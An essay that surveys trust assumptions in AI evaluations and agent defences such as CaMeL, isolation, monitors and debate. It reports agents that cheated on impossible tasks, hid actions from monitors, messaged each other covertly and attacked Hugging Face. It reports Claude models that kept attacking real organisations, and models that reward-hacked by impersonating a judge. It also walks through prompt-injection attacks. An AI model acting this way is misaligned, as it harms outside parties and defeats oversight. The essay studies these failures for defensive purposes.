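ExploitGym, for example, is a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. In each task the model gets a program with a known flaw and has to exploit that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Suppose a model passes 300 tasks, and its developer concludes that it can exploit about a third of flaws like these. The conclusion depends on:

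- the tasks. They must be possible and must resemble the flaws that worry the developer, and the model must not have seen the answers in training.
- the effort to draw out the model's ability. A model with poor tools or too little time will score below what it can do, and so will one that holds back on purpose.
- the grader, which must pass correct solutions and nothing else.
- the record of what the model did.
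- the isolated environment, because a model that can reach the internet can look for answers there.
- the people who set up the machines and choose the settings.
- the premise that the model acts in tests as it does in use.

Developers also want a test to harm nobody outside it, which is a separate policy. They often switch off a model's usual safeguards to measure what it can do, so enforcing this policy depends almost entirely on the test's isolation and the people who configure it.

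### Flawed tasks and graders

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI models' programming ability. It has 500 problems from open-source projects. The model gets the code and a description of a fault, and its repair counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. Three experts reviewed each problem before it was included.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second look at 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. Some hidden tests required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for bug fixes that the description left out.

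That comes to about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the set. A model that solved every other problem and failed these would score about 84 percent, and the best published score was already 80.9 percent. A model could score higher by remembering the answers. OpenAI tested one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems.

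OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. The best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, at least 10 of those 80 points came from broken tasks. Models can score on broken tasks because some of the hidden tests check so little that an incomplete repair passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

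Overly strict tests make a model look weaker than it is, which is the more dangerous error when a developer wants to show that the model can't do something harmful. Lax tests make it look stronger than it is, which is more dangerous when the developer relies on the model to do a job well.

ExploitGym had both problems. Before July 2026, 198 of its tasks had no correct answer from any OpenAI model. The rules also required models to use the specified flaw, but OpenAI's version of the grader checked only the flag. A model could pass by getting the flag some other way, so a pass didn't show that it had exploited anything.

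### Drawing out the ability

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, ran its own tests of leading models on SWE-Bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that staff had to fix faults in the software that ran the test, and that they checked their setup by reproducing the score OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. The matching score shows that the two setups agree, but the model might still score higher with a different one.

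The setup can matter even more when the test is about behaviour. After the July incident described below, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that surround it in ChatGPT. The weights were the same, so a reassuring result in one setup is weak evidence of how the model will behave in another. A company that runs the bare model in its own laboratory can't rely on a test of the ChatGPT version.

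### Recognising a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions, and asked each of 12 models which kind it was reading. They scored the answers by AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

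The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. In 2025 Needham and colleagues reported scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts where the model was carrying out a task, but they used a different collection of transcripts, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

These measurements have their own trust assumptions. A set of questions that works well on one model can understate another's score by up to 0.08. Models also judged transcripts differently depending on which company's model had produced them. Li and colleagues corrected for both, but note that they measured only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it considers during a test that it is being tested.

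Models sometimes mention, unasked, that they are being tested. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet mention being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Anthropic saw such remarks from Claude Sonnet 4.5 rise from 20 to 80 percent over the course of training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found them extremely rare in its own tests. These counts give only a minimum for how often models recognise a test, since a model can do so without writing it down.

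The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test also refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. The link may be partly coincidental, because an obviously harmful request might prompt both the remark and the refusal. Better evidence comes from experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed its compliance with harmful requests. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that a reasoning model's remarks about being tested had little effect on what it did.

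Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, but nobody knows how often it does. A developer can't assume that a model that behaves well in a test will also behave well in deployment, and that assumption is getting weaker as models get better at recognising tests.

### The isolation failures of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym on several models, mainly an internal research model that it never intended to release. The agents (copies of a model working on their own) were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another, but they had both.

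METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs an incident in which about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

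The flawed tasks contributed to the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They had also read that a grader would check how they got the flag, and they tried to get around this check, which didn't exist in OpenAI's version of the test. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

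People had also missed warnings. Agents in training had been leaving each other messages since 12 May, and an internal team saw signs of this late that month. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it didn't know what the messages meant. They had the affected service repaired and let the tests resume. OpenAI had software that monitors what models write while reasoning, but nobody had switched it on for these tests. OpenAI says the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

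The transcripts were also unreliable. METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7 percent of those it examined. The cases it found were small and obvious experiments, but METR can't rule out subtler ones.

OpenAI has since tightened the isolation. It also requires models' written reasoning to be monitored whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for its results. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to report a broken task or stop. The monitor is now part of the trusted base, and it works only while models write their reasoning in a form the monitor can read. The section on safety cases discusses this assumption.

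The incident led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. In these runs, the models didn't have to break any isolation. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

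Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation. Its malicious software ran on 15 real systems.
- An unreleased research model stopped.

Mythos 5 behaved worse because it wrongly thought it was being tested, whereas researchers usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. A developer who tells a model that its surroundings are simulated learns how it behaves when it thinks nothing is at stake.

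Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. This is a fair account of how they began, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after it had recognised that the systems belonged to a real company.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It has promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on suppliers, and it was arranging a review by METR. Casual checking would almost certainly have missed the problem, since someone who read 1,000 of the runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing any of the six. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything either.

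### When models check models

No human team can read all the transcripts, so evaluators give much of the work to other models. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of that model.

METR reports that one analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and one of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR "cannot rule out" that the model lied in some of its analysis. METR says it couldn't have done the investigation in the time available without AI help, which is probably true.

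In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, investigator agents marked 200 tasks as broken, with a researcher making the final judgement, while human engineers marked 249. The biggest gap was in tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4 percent of all tasks and the agents' review in 4.1 percent. Such tests inflate a model's score because they let incomplete work pass. Nothing suggests that the agents overlooked them on purpose, but a developer who relied on the agents' review alone would have kept dozens of tasks that the engineers rejected.

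Anthropic's index of how much of its AI research is led by its own models, published in September 2026, is also circular, because those models made the ratings. If they overrate work by Anthropic models, the index will be too high. The index could also change when Anthropic changes the rating model, even if the research stays the same.

Adding another model to check the checker doesn't solve the problem, because the new model also needs checking and models often share mistakes. The chain of checks can end where a person can easily verify a result. For example, an engineer can run a repair to confirm an agent's report that a hidden test wrongly rejects it, but has no quick way to confirm a report that a million-token transcript contains nothing suspicious. METR's automated search for disguised actions missed several cases that its staff came across by other means. Evaluators can estimate how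 much a checker misses by planting known faults for it to find, although a model that is good at recognising tests may recognise the planted faults.

Using an AI system to judge whether others are safe is circular, because people would first have to know that the system itself is safe. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, and some people think it can't be solved. The researchers Transformer interviewed knew of no public benchmark that shows when a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently.

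In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith argues that people can delegate alignment research to AI systems in stages, starting with the parts they can check. He separates experiments and mathematics, where people have good ways of telling whether a result is right, from conceptual work, where they can only judge a result by thinking about it and have agreed less often. AI systems could do a great deal of the checkable research first, including research on how to check the rest. People could also study how a model behaves on tasks they can check and use that to predict its behavior on tasks they can't.

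The chicken-and-egg argument is a strong reason not to delegate all the work of testing to AI models, but it shouldn't rule out delegating some of it. Lean's users accept proofs from authors they don't trust because the kernel checks each step. Much of the work on tests, such as finding tasks that can't be solved, can also be checked without trusting whoever did it, but a decision about what should count as misbehaviour can't.

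Carlsmith acknowledges that his plan gets much harder if a model is scheming, because it might sabotage its work or deliberately underperform. Checking the model's work can expose sabotage, but it can't reveal a flaw that the model noticed and didn't report. Using the model's performance on tasks people can check to predict its performance on tasks they can't also assumes that it behaves the same way on both, which is close to assuming that it behaves the same way in tests and in use. His case is therefore good for work that people can check, but for other work it depends on an assumption that evidence of models recognizing tests has weakened.

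### What outside evaluators add

An outside evaluator has less to gain from a good result than a company with a release date to meet, so it can more easily decline to give an assessment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an evaluator that refused to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

Outsiders can also test premises that a company takes for granted. Three investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They started with about 285 transcripts, reported that the set was incomplete, and ended up with about 1,300. To check whether anything important was still missing, they picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95 percent of the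 relevant activity on the board.

The investigators still had to trust OpenAI. The company set the dates under investigation, could remove non-public information from the report, and didn't give them access to the main model involved. The agreed scope excluded the causes of the behaviour in training and the quality of the safeguards. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's model. It also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about wording. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work, which could take weeks or months.

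Bringing in an outside evaluator can also make the trusted base larger. Irregular was an outside evaluator, and the internet connection stayed open because each company had misunderstood what the other was doing. Bugs in the formally verified systems described earlier were concentrated where proved code met unproved code, and the boundary between two organisations needs checking for the same reason. Either company could have checked for the open connection by trying to reach the internet from a test machine before the first run.

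## Can the AI model be left outside the trusted base?

An AI agent is a language model with tools, so it can read email, search files or send money. Researchers disagree about whether the model belongs in the agent's trusted base. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, includes the model's weights and its system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. Several designs from the same year leave the model out. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) treats it as an untrusted component that proposes actions, while a small amount of ordinary code controls which of them happen.

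Dehghantanha also calls the model an "untrusted code generator" and tells operators to assume it may obey any malicious instruction that reaches it. This is consistent if "untrusted" means not trustworthy. When an agent's tools carry out any call the model makes, the model can break the security policy and nobody can vouch for it, as with the NSA employee who had the keys.

If the model is in the trusted base, the operator needs evidence that it will behave whatever text an attacker shows it. That evidence is hard to get because training data can be poisoned and models can recognise tests. With the model outside the base, the operator needs evidence only about the code around it, but has to specify in advance what the model may not do, and those rules will sometimes block legitimate work. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) goes furthest in excluding the model. In its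 design, even a supplier who trained the model to evade the safeguards couldn't make it take a forbidden action, because the code doesn't use the model's behaviour to decide who may order an action.

The answer also depends on the policy. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) wants people to have a complete record of what an agent did on their own computer. A kernel that checks and logs every action can provide that record even if the agent behaves badly, so the model is outside the trusted base for that policy. If the policy is instead that the agent makes no foolish choices, the model is inside the base.

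### Can a model enforce its own rules?

The cheapest safeguard is a line in the system prompt, such as "never send files outside the company". The model then acts as its own reference monitor, and Shkolnikov argues that it meets none of the three requirements from 1972:

- **Tamper-proof.** The model reads the rule and an attacker's email as one stream of text, so the email can persuade it to drop the rule.
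- **Always invoked.** Nothing makes the model consult the rule before each action, and in a long conversation it may overlook it.
- **Small enough to verify.** The rule is one line, but whether the model follows it depends on billions of weights.

A second model acting as a guard can meet the middle requirement, because ordinary code can send it every proposed action. It is still too large to verify, and it usually reads the same text the attacker wrote. Bhattarai and Vu argue that someone who controls the wording can fool any filter that uses wording to tell commands from data. They compare this to attacks in which people typed database commands into web forms. Programmers solved that problem by sending commands and data to the database separately. Bhattarai and Vu call their argument a theorem but only sketch a proof. The argument is a good reason not to expect a guarantee from training,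 but it doesn't show how often attacks succeed.

### How CaMeL handles a hostile email

Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025 to keep commands and data apart in an AI agent. Suppose Dana tells her assistant, "Bob has a new email address. Find it in his last message and send him the budget." An attacker called Eve has broken into Bob's account and sent a message that orders the assistant to forward Dana's password-reset emails to her. Based on the description by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, CaMeL would proceed roughly like this:

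1. A "privileged" model sees Dana's request and a description of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that gets Bob's last message, extracts the address, fetches the budget and sends it to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the message and stores it without showing it to the privileged model.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the message and returns an email address. Eve's order may fool this model, but the program has no step that forwards password resets, so none go out.
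4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. The address came from an email, so it counts as untrusted.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that allows or denies the action. Here the policy might require that Dana typed the recipient's address herself or that the recipient may already read the budget.

The programmer Simon Willison proposed the split between two models in 2023. The split stops the forwarding, but Eve could still give her own address as Bob's new one, and the program would send her the budget as planned. CaMeL adds the labels and policies to stop this. However, the policy can't distinguish Bob's real new address from Eve's, so it blocks both, and Dana would have to type the address in herself.

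### What Dana still has to trust

Suppose the policy is that no file goes to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. Both models are then outside the trusted base, which still includes:

- the interpreter, with the operating system and hardware that run it.
- the policies, and the people who wrote one for each tool.
- the labels on incoming data, such as the list of people who may read the budget.
- the tools. The email program has to send the file only to the address it was given.
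- Dana's request, which CaMeL takes as genuine. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a response from a security company, warn that phishing could plant an attacker's text there.
- the premise that nobody can learn secrets from side effects. In one of Tallam and Miller's examples, a program fetches a web page as many times as a secret number, and anyone who can read the page's access log learns the number.

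If the policy is that the assistant does what Dana asked, both models are in the trusted base, since one can write the wrong program and the other can pick the wrong address.

With the policies switched off, the privileged model is trusted for security too. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool and used the file's contents to select among them, which gave the attacker control. In the same reruns, 138 of 141 attacks in another category succeeded against one model with the policies off. With the policies on, every attack failed, but the agent also completed far fewer tasks.

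### How well it works, and what it costs

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 tasks in office work, banking, travel and workplace chat, with attacks that plant instructions in the data. CaMeL's reported success on the tasks varies widely:

- Tallam and Miller give the original result as 67 percent.
- Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. There were no attacks in this test, yet CaMeL blocked at least 17 honest tasks.
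- *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL but that it completed only 29 tasks. The rival completed 59.

These runs used different setups, so the differences between them reveal little about CaMeL. The runs do cast doubt on the statement in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) that CaMeL maintains comparable task performance. CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that with GPT-4o, the median task took about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text as with no defence.

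CaMeL lowers task success less when the models are stronger. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a set of professional tasks that several agents share. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. A likely reason is that the privileged model has to write its program before seeing any data, and stronger models program better. The tests ran CaMeL without policies, so the figures leave out honest tasks that a policy would have blocked.

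Newer models also resist more attacks without added defenses. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that 36.1 percent of attacks worked on an undefended GPT-4.1 and none of 949 worked on GPT-5.5. Zero successes in 949 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4 percent, or 40 successes in 10,000 hostile emails. The benchmark's attacks also don't adapt to the model, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large test in which adaptive attackers had some success against every leading model. GPT-5.5's score is a good reason to prefer it to GPT-4.1, but it doesn't justify removing the interpreter.

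### Agents that give orders to other agents

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that several agents can each follow CaMeL's rules while the whole system fails. A user asked their system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address.

One agent read the database and a second had the contents summarised. Neither agent's privileged model saw the planted text. The second agent put the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions, so its privileged model read the planted text and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

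Their remedy splits each request into instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instructions that contain a tool's output. Averaged over the five models, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2 percent succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none succeeded with the remedy.

CaMeL's policies also check one action at a time. An agent allowed to read confidential documents and to send email outside the company can leak those documents by combining the two permissions. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes software outside the model that records what an agent has done in a session and blocks forbidden combinations of actions.

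To test the software, Muruaga assumed that the attack on the model had already succeeded, and inserted the attacker's action directly after the agent's first legitimate one. This is the right test for a design that doesn't trust the model, because the result doesn't depend on the model resisting the attack. Without the software, 75 to 100 percent of attempts to steal data succeeded, depending on the type of task. With it, none did. The success rate fell from 38.6 to 4.0 percent for destructive actions and from 90.5 to 12.1 percent for manipulation. The software doesn't check the details of every action, so if Dana has asked for a bill to be paid, a payment to Eve may look like part of the task.

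CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before any of it runs. It turns the program into a diagram of its possible steps, and a tool called a model checker then searches every path for one that breaks a rule, such as "isolate a computer only after a person approves". In one test, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the test shows what CaMeL leaves out but not how often that matters.

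### Guaranteed safe AI

These designs control which software actions an agent takes, and *guaranteed safe AI* extends the idea to effects on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use the term for AI systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
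- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. It may produce a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

Suppose an AI system drives a delivery robot across a yard. The specification forbids the robot from moving within one metre of a person. According to the world model, the robot stops within half a second and half a metre, and people move at up to two metres a second in any direction. While the robot is stopping, it can travel half a metre and a person can come one metre closer. The verifier therefore allows it to keep moving only while everyone is more than 2.5 metres away.

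The AI system that steers the robot is outside the trusted base, provided that the motors obey only approved commands. For Dalrymple and colleagues, it doesn't matter how the system was built or whether anyone understands it. The world model, the specification and the verifier are all trusted, as are the robot's sensors and brakes. If the verifier produces a proof, a small proof checker can replace it in the trusted base. But even with a valid proof, the robot can collide with someone running through the yard at four metres a second, who can cover two metres while it stops.

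An AI model can also re-enter the trusted base if it is used in the checking. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building world models and specifications by how much safety they would provide. The options include world models that are trained simulators nobody can inspect, and specifications that use neural networks to connect a word such as "person" to what the sensors detect. If such a network mistakes a person in a raincoat for a tarpaulin, a robot may not stop for them.

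### Can anyone specify "harmful"?

The most serious objection is that nobody has an adequate specification or world model for open-ended harms. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty with the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it. A rule against advice that the chatbot itself "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read a model's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

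They give three replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model:

- The guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that the verifier has proved safe is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in 1,000, that is 90 percent for 100 steps but only 37 percent for 1,000. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, which becomes another trust assumption.
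- An AI system that can carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. This is only partly convincing. A planner can choose a route it understands, while a guarantee has to cover every route the system might take. The planner's knowledge may also be in a form that people can't read.
- Every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least states them. This is the best of the three replies, and Heiser's advice to make assumptions explicit supports it. It is a better argument for writing the assumptions down than for calling the result "guaranteed".

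Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest modelling people as free to do anything within a stated range, as the robot's world model does with walking speed. But people might do so many things with a chatbot's answer that hardly any useful answer would pass.

The agent designs of 2026 make progress on a narrower problem. In CaMeLoT, the diagram of steps serves as a world model, the rules as a specification and the model checker as a verifier. A language model can help draft the rules from a user's request by choosing from fixed forms, which ordinary code then translates. But the diagram covers only the agent's program, so it can show that an email goes out after approval but not what the recipient will do with it. Engineers can also write specifications for controllers that keep a drone or a robot from hitting things. None of this specifies what counts as harmful advice. *Governable AI* (Wang,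 Liang and colleagues, 2025) plans for models that may work against their developers, but it still has to assume that people can write adequate safety rules.

### What the rules don't reach

Tallam and Miller describe a document with a hidden line that tells the reader to forward the file to an outside address. An AI assistant includes the line in its summary, and the user forwards the file. No rule about the assistant's actions would prevent this, because the user is the one who sends it.

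*The LLMbda Calculus* reports that two attacks succeeded in the original tests of CaMeL. In one, the user had told the agent to follow a document that contained a payment request. In the other, the agent quoted planted hotel reviews, and the benchmark's automatic check counted this as a successful attack. Microsoft's FIDES (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*) also labels data and enforces rules in ordinary code, but its policies did not cover one of these attacks.

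Shkolnikov therefore separates the proof based on the code, which covers who can order an action, from the experiments, which measure how well the answers resist planted instructions. The design raised the share of attacks withstood from 27 to 94 percent, or to 87 percent when the attackers adapted. The test used one model, so the figures may not apply to others.

Data can also do harm by affecting which of the program's existing steps run. If Dana asks the assistant to delete a calendar entry when an email says the meeting is off, Eve can get the entry deleted by sending such an email. Something similar happened to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice got past the extra checks in one banner format.

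Bhattarai and Vu accept that their design prevents only actions that the user isn't permitted to take. Someone who is allowed to send email can still send a cruel or misleading message. In the job-applicant example, a summary could reach only Julie, as the rules require, and still be unfair to one of the candidates. To notice this, someone would have to compare the summary with the applications.

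## Can a trusted but weaker judge check a stronger AI system?

Checking a summary against the pile of job applications it describes is tedious, but anyone who can read can do it. Checking 50,000 lines of code, or a medical argument that the reader could never have written, is much harder. In those cases, the person checking is both the trusted component and the weaker party.

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory they take to solve, has an encouraging result on this question. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. This lets it check claims it could never work out alone.

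### Checking a sum without adding it up

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the sum-check protocol in 1990. A small example uses the formula g(x, y) = 3xy + 2x + y, where x and y can each be 0 or 1. The four cases give 0, 1, 2 and 6, which add up to 9. A prover claims this total, and the verifier uses the protocol to check it without adding up the cases. Both calculate modulo 101.

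1. The prover adds the two cases for y, leaves x open and sends the result, 7x + 1. The verifier tries 0 and 1 for x, gets 1 and 8, and confirms that they add up to 9.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 40. The prover's line gives 281, which is 79 modulo 101, so the prover now has to defend 79.
3. The prover puts 40 into the formula, leaves y open and sends 20y + 80. At 0 and 1 this gives 80 and 100, which add up to 180, or 79 as required.
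4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 7. The line gives 220, or 18. The verifier then calculates g(40, 7), gets 927, which is also 18, and accepts the claim.

A prover who claims a total of 10 has to send a wrong line in step 1. Two different lines cross at most once, so the wrong line gives the right value for at most one of the 101 numbers the verifier might pick. Otherwise the prover must defend another false value in step 3, and the verifier's own calculation exposes it in step 4. Cheating succeeds at most 2 times in 101.

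With four cases, adding would have been quicker. But a formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ cases, too many for any computer to add up. The verifier still needs only 100 rounds and one calculation of its own. Adi Shamir, who also invented the secret-sharing method described earlier, extended the idea to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding the best move in a game with a limited number of turns.

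### Debate puts a person in the verifier's place

The verifier's random questions work because a formula has a value at every point, but nobody has a formula for whether a summary is fair. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using a second AI system to find the right questions. Both systems see the same question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

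One of their examples, scaled down, is counting the prime numbers up to 100. There are 25, but Alice claims 26. She has to say how many are in each half, and she claims 15 up to 50 and 11 above it. Bob disputes the second figure, so she has to split that half too. After seven halvings, she is claiming that a single number, perhaps 91, is prime. The judge only has to check her additions and notice that 91 is 7 × 13.

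In theory, a debate like this can also settle any question in PSPACE. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge follows an exact procedure. Irving and colleagues call this result an analogy. For real people and AI systems, the proposal depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which only experiments can test.

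A developer who trains a model this way is trusting:

- the judge, who has to get the last disputed point right. Human time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict people's verdicts, and that model would then be trusted as well.
- the rules. In a small experiment, debaters revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple image classifier, which was the judge. The classifier got 59.4 percent of digits right from random pixels. The honest debater won 88.9 percent of the time if the liar had to name a false digit at the start, but 74.4 percent if the liar could keep changing the story.
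- training that reaches honest play. Both debaters have to become good at finding flaws, and neither may learn to go easy on the other.
- the premise that the model stays honest afterwards. Developers can drop the debates once training is over, so a user gets an answer that no opponent has challenged.

### Debates about a story the judge can't read

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave debaters science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens and hid them from the judge. Each question had two possible answers, and a model argued for each. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked questions.

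| How the judge decided | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60% | 48% |
| After questioning one adviser | 78% | 54% |
| After a debate | 88% | 76% |

When Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive arguments, AI judges became more accurate after debates and less accurate after listening to a single adviser. This is the study's most encouraging result, because future models will probably be more persuasive. But the debaters' only advantage over the judges was that they had read the story. They could make up for that gap by quoting the story, but a judge who can't follow an argument needs a different kind of help.

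*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore added tasks in mathematics, logic and science where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The judges were AI models standing in for people. They were more accurate with debate than with the single adviser on all nine tasks, but when they could see everything, debate helped little or not at all compared with answering alone. When the adviser could choose which answer to defend, judges believed it equally often whether its choice was right or wrong, so training on their verdicts would have reinforced its mistakes. Judges followed wrong choices less often in debates.

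### Experiments since 2024

Later studies have examined when debate works. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve programming problems and visual puzzles, a critic agree or disagree with its answer, and a weaker model judge whether the answer was right. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and had no effect in the other two.

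In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when a critic was involved because it took the critic's word. A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rebuttals added no measurable improvement. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible.

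These experiments used debate to help a judge, not to train the debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested debate as a training method. They trained a model on mathematics problems, with a smaller, fixed model as the judge. Without a critic, the trained model learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or another participant. Its accuracy eventually fell while its rewards rose.

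When a critic was trained at the same time, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent instead of 72.6 and stayed high. Training on the correct answers, which the judge didn't have, gave 77.3 percent accuracy. Debate also overcame instructions to give wrong answers, though Kenton and colleagues call that a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive might behave differently.

In early runs, the critic also learned to write longer and longer critiques, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to at most 150 words, which also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error fully. They think that without such limits, debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them.

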